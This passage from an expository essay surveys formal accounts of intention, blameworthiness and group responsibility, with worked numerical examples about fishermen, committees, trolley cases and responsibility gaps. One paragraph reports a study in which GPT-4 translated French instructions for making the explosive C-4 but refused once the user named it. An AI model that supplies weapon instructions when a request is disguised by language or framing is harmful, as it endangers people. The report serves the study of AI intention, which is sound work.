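Ward and colleagues instead fix outcomes only in certain causal settings. They say an agent *intentionally causes* an outcome in a setting if fixing the outcome there is part of a smallest set of changes that would make an alternative at least as good as the agent's choice. Recommending addictive videos is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and the alternative is worth 0.5. Raising 0.5 to 1.4 requires fixing the user's watching in every setting where the user is awake. Fixing anything in the settings where the user is asleep makes no difference. The algorithm therefore intentionally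 causes the user to watch, but only when the user is awake.

This solves the problem of the sleeping user but gives strange results for Louis. Suppose he wants only Rufus dead and there are just two settings. He would escape in the first, which has probability 0.9, and go to jail in the second, which has probability 0.1. Planting the bomb is worth 80. If Rufus's death is fixed only in the setting where Louis escapes, not planting the bomb is already worth 90. The setting with jail is therefore superfluous, so if the police catch Louis, he counts as not having intentionally caused Rufus's death.

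If the modeller describes the same situation with ten equally likely settings, and Louis goes to jail in one of them, fixing the death in any eight is enough. Some of these groups of eight include the jail setting, so Louis now intentionally causes the death there too. But whether he intentionally causes the death should not depend on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities.

Ward and colleagues also conclude that agents never intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same whatever they did. Frankfurt's example contradicts this. Suppose Jones knows that if he did not poison Smith, Black would certainly persuade him to shoot Smith. Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones, but having to shoot him would reduce that value by 1, so poisoning Smith is worth 10 and not poisoning him is worth 9.

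Fixing Smith's death leaves the alternative worth 9, because Jones would still shoot. Fixing only the fact that Jones does not shoot makes the alternative worth 0, because Smith lives. Fixing both makes it worth 10, as good as the poison. Jones therefore intends to affect Smith's death under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, and intentionally causes it under Ward and colleagues' definition, although Smith would have died anyway.

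Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that Jones intends to kill Smith even when Black's certain success reduces Jones's blameworthiness to 0. Their definition supports this only if Jones has some further reason to prefer poison, such as a dislike of guns. If he didn't mind shooting, both options would be worth 10 before we held anything fixed, and he would intend to affect nothing. We therefore can't rely on intention to hold someone accountable for a death that was certain to happen.

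An observer who does not know an agent's utilities can sometimes test for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. Ward and colleagues tried this with the language model GPT-4. When they instructed it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

The test can mislead if the guarantee also changes what the agent believes. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. Alternatively, naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

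### How people judge intentions

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues developed an earlier version of the definition and compared its predictions with people's judgements. They represent a decision as a diagram of actions, outcomes and utilities. The agent's intention is the smallest set of expected outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change the agent's best plan. Under this definition, as under the later one, the agent in the loop case intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

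This account of intention covers plans with several steps. Suppose a trolley is heading for one person, and a switch would send it towards five others. A second switch could then divert it onto an empty track. An agent who throws the first switch seems to endanger four more people, but this may be permissible if the agent intends to throw the second as well.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online to read scenarios in which a man called Hank threw the switch. Each scenario had the layout of the ordinary trolley problem, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. At least one track always held a single person, which left 11 combinations. Participants answered yes or no to whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track.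 They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

More participants found the act permissible when it saved more people or killed fewer. They found killing the brother less permissible than killing a stranger to save the same number of people, and saving the brother less permissible as more strangers died. In every scenario, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save people than to kill them. They were most likely to think he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when his brother was on the side track.

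To predict these answers, the researchers assumed that observers infer from Hank's choice what he probably wanted. In their model, an observer starts with a 10% probability that Hank wants to kill as many people as possible. If he doesn't, there is a 5% chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. The observer also assigns a 55% probability that Hank favours loved ones, in which case his brother counts as much as 30 strangers. The predicted permissibility is a weighted average of the probability that Hank did not intend harm (weight 0.8) and the net number of lives saved (weight 0.2), each converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

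For example, suppose Hank saves five people by killing one, and observers think there is a 10% chance that he intended harm. The model then predicts that about 80% of people will find the act permissible. If he saves one person by killing five, and observers think there is a 50% chance that he intended harm, it predicts about 20%.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with participants' average answers. A version with three adjustable parameters instead of five still reached 0.95. This is good evidence that people infer an agent's intentions from what the agent's choice reveals about their preferences.

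The experiment is weaker evidence for the definition of intention itself, because all 11 scenarios had the same causal structure and so did not vary whether a death was a means or a side effect. For that distinction, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier findings that people consider the loop less permissible. Those findings fit the prediction that the agent intends to hit the man, but they are not a comparable numerical test. Neither set of results tests cases like the dinner invitation, in which the definition needs counterfactuals.

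### Why praise requires intention

An agent can be blameworthy for an unintended outcome, such as a death caused by careless driving. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people usually do not praise someone for an unintended good outcome. If a burglar breaks a window and lets out a gas that would have killed the people asleep inside, the burglar saves their lives but deserves no praise for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore set the degree of praiseworthiness to 0 for unintended outcomes.

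For intended outcomes, they compare the act only with a default such as doing nothing, so Bob earns no praise for not shooting Tom. Let δ now be the amount by which the act raises the probability of the good outcome above its probability under the default. Praise starts at δ and increases with the cost of the act. They appear to intend a formula such as

praise = δ + (1 − δ) × x / M,

where M is a large number that fixes how much cost matters, and x is the extra cost, relative to the default, of the least costly act that would have been at least as effective. In their printed formula, M + x takes the place of x, which would make praise greater than 1 whenever x is positive.

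With δ = 0.5, x = 20 and M = 100, praise is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Because the calculation uses the least costly act, people get no extra praise for unnecessary effort. If someone chooses an act with a cost of 80 mainly for another purpose, and an act with a cost of 20 would have helped just as much, praise is based only on the cost of 20.

Praise requires intention, so it can fail the intervention test even when δ passes. Suppose it is good for Rita to stay at home because she needs rest. Inviting Karl raises the probability that she stays from 0.5 to 1 in both models, so δ is 0.5. In model 1, the host intends her to stay at home and earns praise of at least 0.5, while in model 2 the host earns none.

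## Blame for what a group could have avoided

The single-agent formula takes everyone else's behaviour as given, which is a problem when many people contribute to the same harm. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, 100 fishermen make their living from a lake whose fish will all die out if 10 or more of them overfish this year. Each fisherman thinks that at least 10 others will very probably overfish, so he decides to take what he can while there are still fish. They all overfish, and the fish die out.

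A fisherman's choice makes a difference only if exactly nine others overfish. Suppose each fisherman thinks that every other fisherman has an independent 20% chance of overfishing. The probability that exactly nine of the other 99 do so is about 0.0017, and so is δ for overfishing rather than holding back. The scores of all 100 fishermen add up to only 0.17, although together they could have kept the fish alive. A judge can't easily solve this by replacing the fishermen's beliefs with more reasonable ones, because their predictions came true.

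Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the problem in their own version of the example. They found it disconcerting that each of 100 fishermen might score well below 1/100, the score one might intuitively give each if they all caught the same amount. They suggested scoring the fishermen as if they were a single agent and then dividing that score among them, but left the details to further research.

### What the group could have brought about

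The fishermen had more options than overfishing or holding back. For example, they could have lobbied politicians to limit catches or installed sensors to monitor each person's catch. A complete causal model would describe all these possibilities and how people would respond to them, but Friedenberg and Halpern think one may be too difficult to build. They leave out these steps and compare only the results.

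Let E1 be an epistemic state that describes the situation as it was, and let E2 be one that the group could have brought about by acting together. In E2, sensors might make each fisherman less likely to overfish. E2 also covers any side effects. For example, taking all the fishermen out on a boat to encourage a sense of responsibility may pollute the lake, which also affects the fish.

For an outcome φ, let Pr1(φ) and Pr2(φ) be its probabilities in E1 and E2. The group version of avoidability is

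δ(E1, E2, φ) = max(0, Pr1(φ) − Pr2(φ)).

The cost c(G, E) is what the members of group G would together expect to pay to bring about E, including the cost of coordinating and the cost of what they do afterwards. The *degree of group blameworthiness* relative to E2 is

gb(G, E1, E2, φ) = δ(E1, E2, φ) × (N − max(c(G, E2) − c(G, E1), 0)) / N.

As with a single agent, the overall score is the highest score for any alternative, which here means any E2 the group could bring about at finite cost. A group that can't bring about any alternative scores 0. A group never scores lower than a smaller group within it, because the smaller group can still do whatever it could have done by itself.

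Suppose the fish are certain to die out as things stand, and sensors would lower the probability to 0.1. With N = 1,000, an extra cost of 200 gives the fishermen a group score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If no two fishermen speak the same language, the extra cost of coordinating might be 950, and the score would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The cost covers what the group would have had to do, regardless of whether the members wanted to do it, so fishermen who refuse to lobby because it is expensive still had that option.

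Using total cost makes N harder to choose. If each of 100 fishermen had to give up something worth 9, the total would be 900, and with N = 1,000 the cost would reduce the group's score by 90%. With the same N, a single person who gave up something worth 9 would get a reduction of less than 1%. N therefore has to grow with the size of the group, so that many small sacrifices don't excuse the group as much as one enormous sacrifice would.

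### Dividing the group's score

Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms for dividing the score among the members:

- **Efficiency.** The members' shares add up to the score of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** A member's share does not depend on the member's name, so interchangeable members get equal shares.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If a member adds at least as much to the score of every possible group in situation X as in situation Y, the member's share is at least as large in X as in Y.

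H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only one rule satisfies all three. It is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the benefits of cooperation. If there are n people, and |G| is the number of people in group G, the share of person j is

Σ [(|G| − 1)! (n − |G|)! / n!] × [gb(G) − gb(G without j)],

summed over all groups G that contain j. This is easier to understand as an average. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time, and record how much each one raises the group's score on joining. A member's share is the average of these increases over all possible orders.

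Suppose Ann would score 0.2 alone, Bill would score 0.1 alone, and together they would score 0.8.

| Order of joining | Ann adds | Bill adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Bill | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bill, then Ann | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.35** |

Most of the 0.8 comes from what they could have done only together. They split that part equally, so Ann's share exceeds Bill's by 0.1, the same as the difference between their individual scores.

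If the fishermen are interchangeable, each gets a hundredth of the group's 0.72, or 0.0072. This is about four times the individual score of 0.0017 but still close to zero. With 1,000 fishermen and the same group score, each share would be below 0.001. The method assigns a high degree of blame to the group, as it should, but can't do so for any one of many similar members.

### A committee that fails to pass a bill

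Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the method with a committee of seven voting on a bill that needs four votes to pass. Everyone agrees that it would be better for the bill to pass, but members may benefit from voting no if it passes anyway, for instance because of their constituents' opinions. Five members vote no, and the bill fails.

Member 1, who voted no, believed beforehand that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. Member 1 also believed that any n members could apply social pressure at a total cost of 100n, which would raise everyone else's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. If Member 1 joined the group, Member 1 could also switch to yes at an additional cost of 2,000. The table gives scores for other members with slightly different beliefs, costs or votes.

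| Member | Difference from Member 1 | Group's score | Member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | switching to yes costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | pressure costs 150n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | others start with a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

A cost weight of N = 5,000 reproduces these scores. If Member 1 votes no and nobody applies pressure, the bill passes with probability 0.544. Pressure from all seven members raises each other member's chance of voting yes from 60% to 95%, and the bill's chance of passing to 0.998. The increase is 0.453 and the cost is 700, so the group's score is 0.453 × (1 − 700/5,000) = 0.390. This plan doesn't require Member 1 or Member 2 to switch, so Member 2's lower cost of switching leaves the group's score at 0.390. The lower cost does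 raise Member 2's own share, because some smaller groups would do best by having Member 2 switch.

With weaker pressure, there is less the group could have done, so its score falls from 0.390 to 0.317. Surprisingly, though, Member 3's share is higher than Member 1's. We can see why by calculating how much each of them would add to groups of different sizes.

| Others already in the group | Member 1 adds (strong pressure) | Member 3 adds (weak pressure) |
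|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| **Average** | **0.073** | **0.079** |

When pressure is strong, six members can raise the others' chances of voting yes to 90%, so a seventh can barely raise them further. Six members raise these chances only to 78% when pressure is weak, which leaves the seventh able to make a noticeable difference. In groups with only one or two others, weak pressure has little effect, so Member 3's option of switching to yes matters more. A member's share of the blame therefore depends on how much the group needs that member, and that need can increase as the group becomes less effective.

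The shares add up to the group's score only if one uses the same beliefs for everyone. If each of the six members in the first table is scored by their own beliefs, their shares already total 0.487, more than the group's score under Member 1's beliefs. But if one uses Member 1's beliefs for everyone, the other six each get about 0.053, whether they voted yes or no, because Member 1 has the same beliefs about all of them. Friedenberg and Halpern say it isn't clear what a group's epistemic state would be, and they allow a judge to use either one member's beliefs or what society thinks a reasonable member would believe.

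### How many votes would have to change

Chockler and Halpern had earlier proposed a measure based on what people actually did. If an act caused an outcome, its *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0. They use an older version of the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation, in which one can change other facts as well as hold them fixed when testing whether an act is a cause. A single vote in a landslide can therefore be a cause by itself.

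Suppose a candidate wins by 6–5. If any one supporter had voted the other way, the candidate would have lost, so k = 0 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is 1001–0, each has a degree of 1/501. In the fishermen example, each fisherman has a degree of 1/91 if all 100 overfish, because 90 others would have to hold back first. If only 20 overfish, each of the 20 has a degree of 1/11, and if exactly 10 do, each of the 10 has a degree of 1.

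The supporters' degrees of responsibility add up to 6 after the 6–5 vote and to about 1.8 after the 11–0 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

Counting changes can give strange results because it ignores how large or likely the changes are. In an example from Halpern, one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one, and both support the winner. If the first voter can split the 1,000 votes, changing to a 500–500 split would make the second voter's vote decisive. That is a single change, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the first voter has to cast all 1,000 votes for the same candidate, the second voter's degree is 0.

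The degree of responsibility assumes that one knows all the facts. For someone who is uncertain beforehand, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility. In their example, Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely:

| Situation | Degree of responsibility if Suzy throws | Does the bottle survive if she doesn't? |
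|---|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 0 | no |
| Both rocks will hit at the same time | 1/2 | no |
| Suzy's rock will hit first, ahead of Billy's | 1 | no |
| Billy will not throw | 1 | yes |

Her degree of blame is 5/8, the average of the second column. Her δ is 1/4, because avoidability includes only the situation in which holding back would save the bottle. Similarly, a voter who is sure that everyone else will support the winner has a degree of blame of 1/6 in an 11–0 vote, but a δ of 0.

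The degree of responsibility is easy to calculate if everyone knows how people voted and how the votes are counted, because the result of every change is certain. When there are hidden factors, the degree of responsibility depends on counterfactuals about the actual case, as causation does. In the coin models, the degree of blame for choosing A = 1 is 0 in model 1 and 0.5 in model 2. The degree of responsibility and the degree of blame therefore both fail the intervention test.

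Group blameworthiness passes the test if the expected costs are taken as given, because it then requires only the probability of the outcome as things stand and under each collective action. The Shapley shares pass too, since they are averages of differences between group scores. A judge scoring the fishermen needs to know how much sensors would have reduced the risk, but not whether the fish would have survived in this particular year.

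### Is collective blame divisible?

The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility cannot always be divided among the members of a group. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient contributes a definite amount. Friedenberg and Halpern think Cooper would reject Efficiency in such cases.

The Shapley value gives each member a number even when nobody could have done anything alone. If Ann and Bill could do nothing separately but score 0.8 together, each gets 0.4. These numbers come from Symmetry rather than from any separate contribution. Someone who agrees with Cooper can accept 0.8 as the group's score and regard the two 0.4s as a convention.

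Efficiency can also lower the scores of people who could each have prevented the harm alone, even though the method is meant to stop people from hiding behind a group. Suppose two bystanders watch a swimmer drown, and either could have saved the swimmer at no cost. If each knew that the other would do nothing, the single-agent formula gives each a score of 1. The group's score is also 1, so the Shapley shares are 0.5 each. With ten bystanders, the shares would be 0.1. The problem is milder in the committee. Member 1 could have raised the bill's chance of passing from 0.544 to 0.821 by switching to yes without applying any pressure. The single-agent formula gives a score of 0.276 × 0.6 = 0.166, more than twice Member 1's share of 0.073.

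Liability is not always reduced in this way. When defendants are *jointly and severally liable*, the injured party can recover the full damages from any one of them, who must then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think it more reasonable to attribute this rule to other considerations, such as the risk that one defendant cannot pay, than to a judgment that each defendant is fully to blame. They expect blameworthiness to matter when the defendant who paid seeks a contribution from the others.

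A division is most useful at that second stage. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to cases in which the damage from each person's act depends on what others did earlier. Ferey and Dehez found that the results fit some earlier court decisions well. For the first stage, a judge could use the bystanders' individual scores of 1. The two kinds of score measure different things, so a judge can use both.

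### When doing better increases blame

Friedenberg and Halpern consider only situations in which each person acts once. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study groups that make a series of decisions towards a common goal. They measure how far the group's expected result falls short of the best possible one and divide this shortfall among the members. They find that a member's Shapley share can rise when that member makes a better choice, even though everyone else behaves the same.

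A rescue with no costs shows how this can happen. Anna and Ben could certainly have saved a swimmer together in a rowing boat that needs two people. Ben stays at home. Anna can wait by the boat, which achieves nothing without him, or throw a rope, which gives the swimmer a 10% chance of survival. If she throws the rope, Ben could not have used the boat alone.

| | Anna waits by the boat | Anna throws the rope |
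|---|---|---|
| Probability that the swimmer drowns | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reduction Anna could have made alone | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reduction Ben could have made alone | 1 | 0 |
| Reduction they could have made together | 1 | 0.9 |
| Anna's Shapley share | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Ben's Shapley share | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Anna's share of the blame rises from 0.05 to 0.45 when she throws the rope, even though that is the best she can do without Ben. If she knows that he won't come, a rule that penalises her for throwing the rope gives her a reason to let the swimmer drown. One could defend the increase if she thinks he might still come, because waiting by the boat keeps the better plan available to him.

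Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of dividing blame can avoid this while also satisfying Efficiency, Symmetry and the requirement that members who add nothing to any group get no blame. They propose *average participation*, which gives up Efficiency. It splits the loss that each possible group could have avoided equally among that group's members, leaving out anyone who never makes a difference, and then averages the results over all the groups. Anna's blame is then 0.2 if she waits and 0.15 if she throws the rope. In the rope case, Anna's and Ben's shares add up to only 0.3, although together they could have lowered the probability of death by 0.9.

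Triantafyllou and colleagues confirmed the problem in a simulation where one agent moves across a grid and a second can overrule it. The second agent decides when to intervene by predicting what the first will do. Average participation gave the second agent the least blame when that agent's predictions were based on a correct model, but the Shapley value did not.

They also consider a judge who isn't sure how the members behaved. The judge can avoid blaming anyone too much by giving each member the lowest share of blame compatible with the evidence, but then some of the blame goes to nobody.

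### When nobody could have guaranteed a better outcome

Another way to assess group decisions is to ignore probabilities and ask whether any individual could have guaranteed a different outcome, whatever the others did. If none could, there is a *responsibility gap*. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that the term is also used when a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. The fishermen's case is a gap in both senses, because no fisherman could have guaranteed that the fish survived, but any 91 of them could have done so by holding back.

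*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) illustrates such gaps with the procedure for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The president has to authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. If the president does not authorise a launch, nobody is responsible for the missiles not launching, because even the president could not guarantee that both officers would turn their keys.

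Avoiding all gaps is very demanding. They prove that if there are only two possible outcomes and everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that however the decisions go, at some point one person can guarantee either outcome. For example, a dean might either decide a question or hand it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member is responsible for the result, but the dean always is, because the dean could have chosen the opposite.

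The theorem does not hold if there are three possible outcomes. It also needs changes if people lack information. For example, someone who draws the wrong straw could have avoided it by drawing another, but did not know which one to draw.

Sharing responsibility among several people can obscure who is accountable, so one might also want to avoid it. Naumov and Tao (2025) show in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that two people can avoid it only if one of them decides alone, and that larger groups again need an elected dictatorship.

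Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, instead treat shared responsibility as a safeguard. They begin with three factories and three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its waste in lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in A or C. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die. The factories choose in order. Suppose factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses C. Factory 3 then kills fish whatever it does, and none of the three could ever have guaranteed that all the fish survived.

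If one company controlled factories 2 and 3, it could always respond to factory 1's choice by using the other two lakes, which would close the gap. Giving one company control of factories 1 and 2 would not. Mohsen and Naumov then look for ways to assign the decisions so that at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. They prove that if such an assignment exists, there is also one with only k agents, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding it. These assignments can avoid dictatorship because only harmful outcomes need someone responsible.

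This helps in designing an organisation, but it does not determine how much to blame the three independent factories. Avoidability can, because it doesn't require a guarantee. If factory 2 expected factory 3 to choose at random, choosing B would have left a 50% chance that all the fish survived. Choosing C reduced this chance to zero, so factory 2's δ for the deaths is 0.5.

Holding the other agents' behaviour fixed can also remove a gap. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) do this in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, which relates actual causation to a group's ability to prevent an outcome. The group chooses its actions while the other agents follow the causal model. If exactly ten fishermen overfish, each of the ten could have saved the fish, given what the others did, though none could have guaranteed it.

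### Does the group have to be an agent?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, which may seem to require that they really are one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a formal test for this. A group is a collective agent if a simpler model, in which one agent rationally pursues a goal, correctly predicts what the group does, including how it would respond to changes. Any behaviour is rational for an agent that is indifferent to everything, so the paper also defines a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour varies with its circumstances.

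One of their examples is a learning system with two parts. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" predicts will earn a high reward, and the critic is trained only to predict accurately. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective, but one can model the two together as an agent that does.

Friedenberg and Halpern's formula can give the fishermen a high blame score because it requires only that they could have coordinated at a reasonable cost. They need not be a collective agent that aims to preserve the fish, and they are not one, since such an agent would not have overfished. Being well organised matters indirectly, because it can lower the cost of coordinating. A fishing cooperative with regular meetings could agree on limits more easily than 100 strangers could.

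The cost of coordination is also the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Friedenberg and Halpern assign this cost without modelling how the fishermen would reach an agreement, but a judge would have to consider how they would reach it to justify a figure of 200 rather than 950. The later work on sequential decisions and responsibility gaps does not help, because groups in those models can agree on their best joint plan at no cost. Friedenberg and Halpern planned experiments on whether people blame groups less when coordination seems difficult. The results could support including the cost in the formula, but a judge would still have to estimate it in each case.
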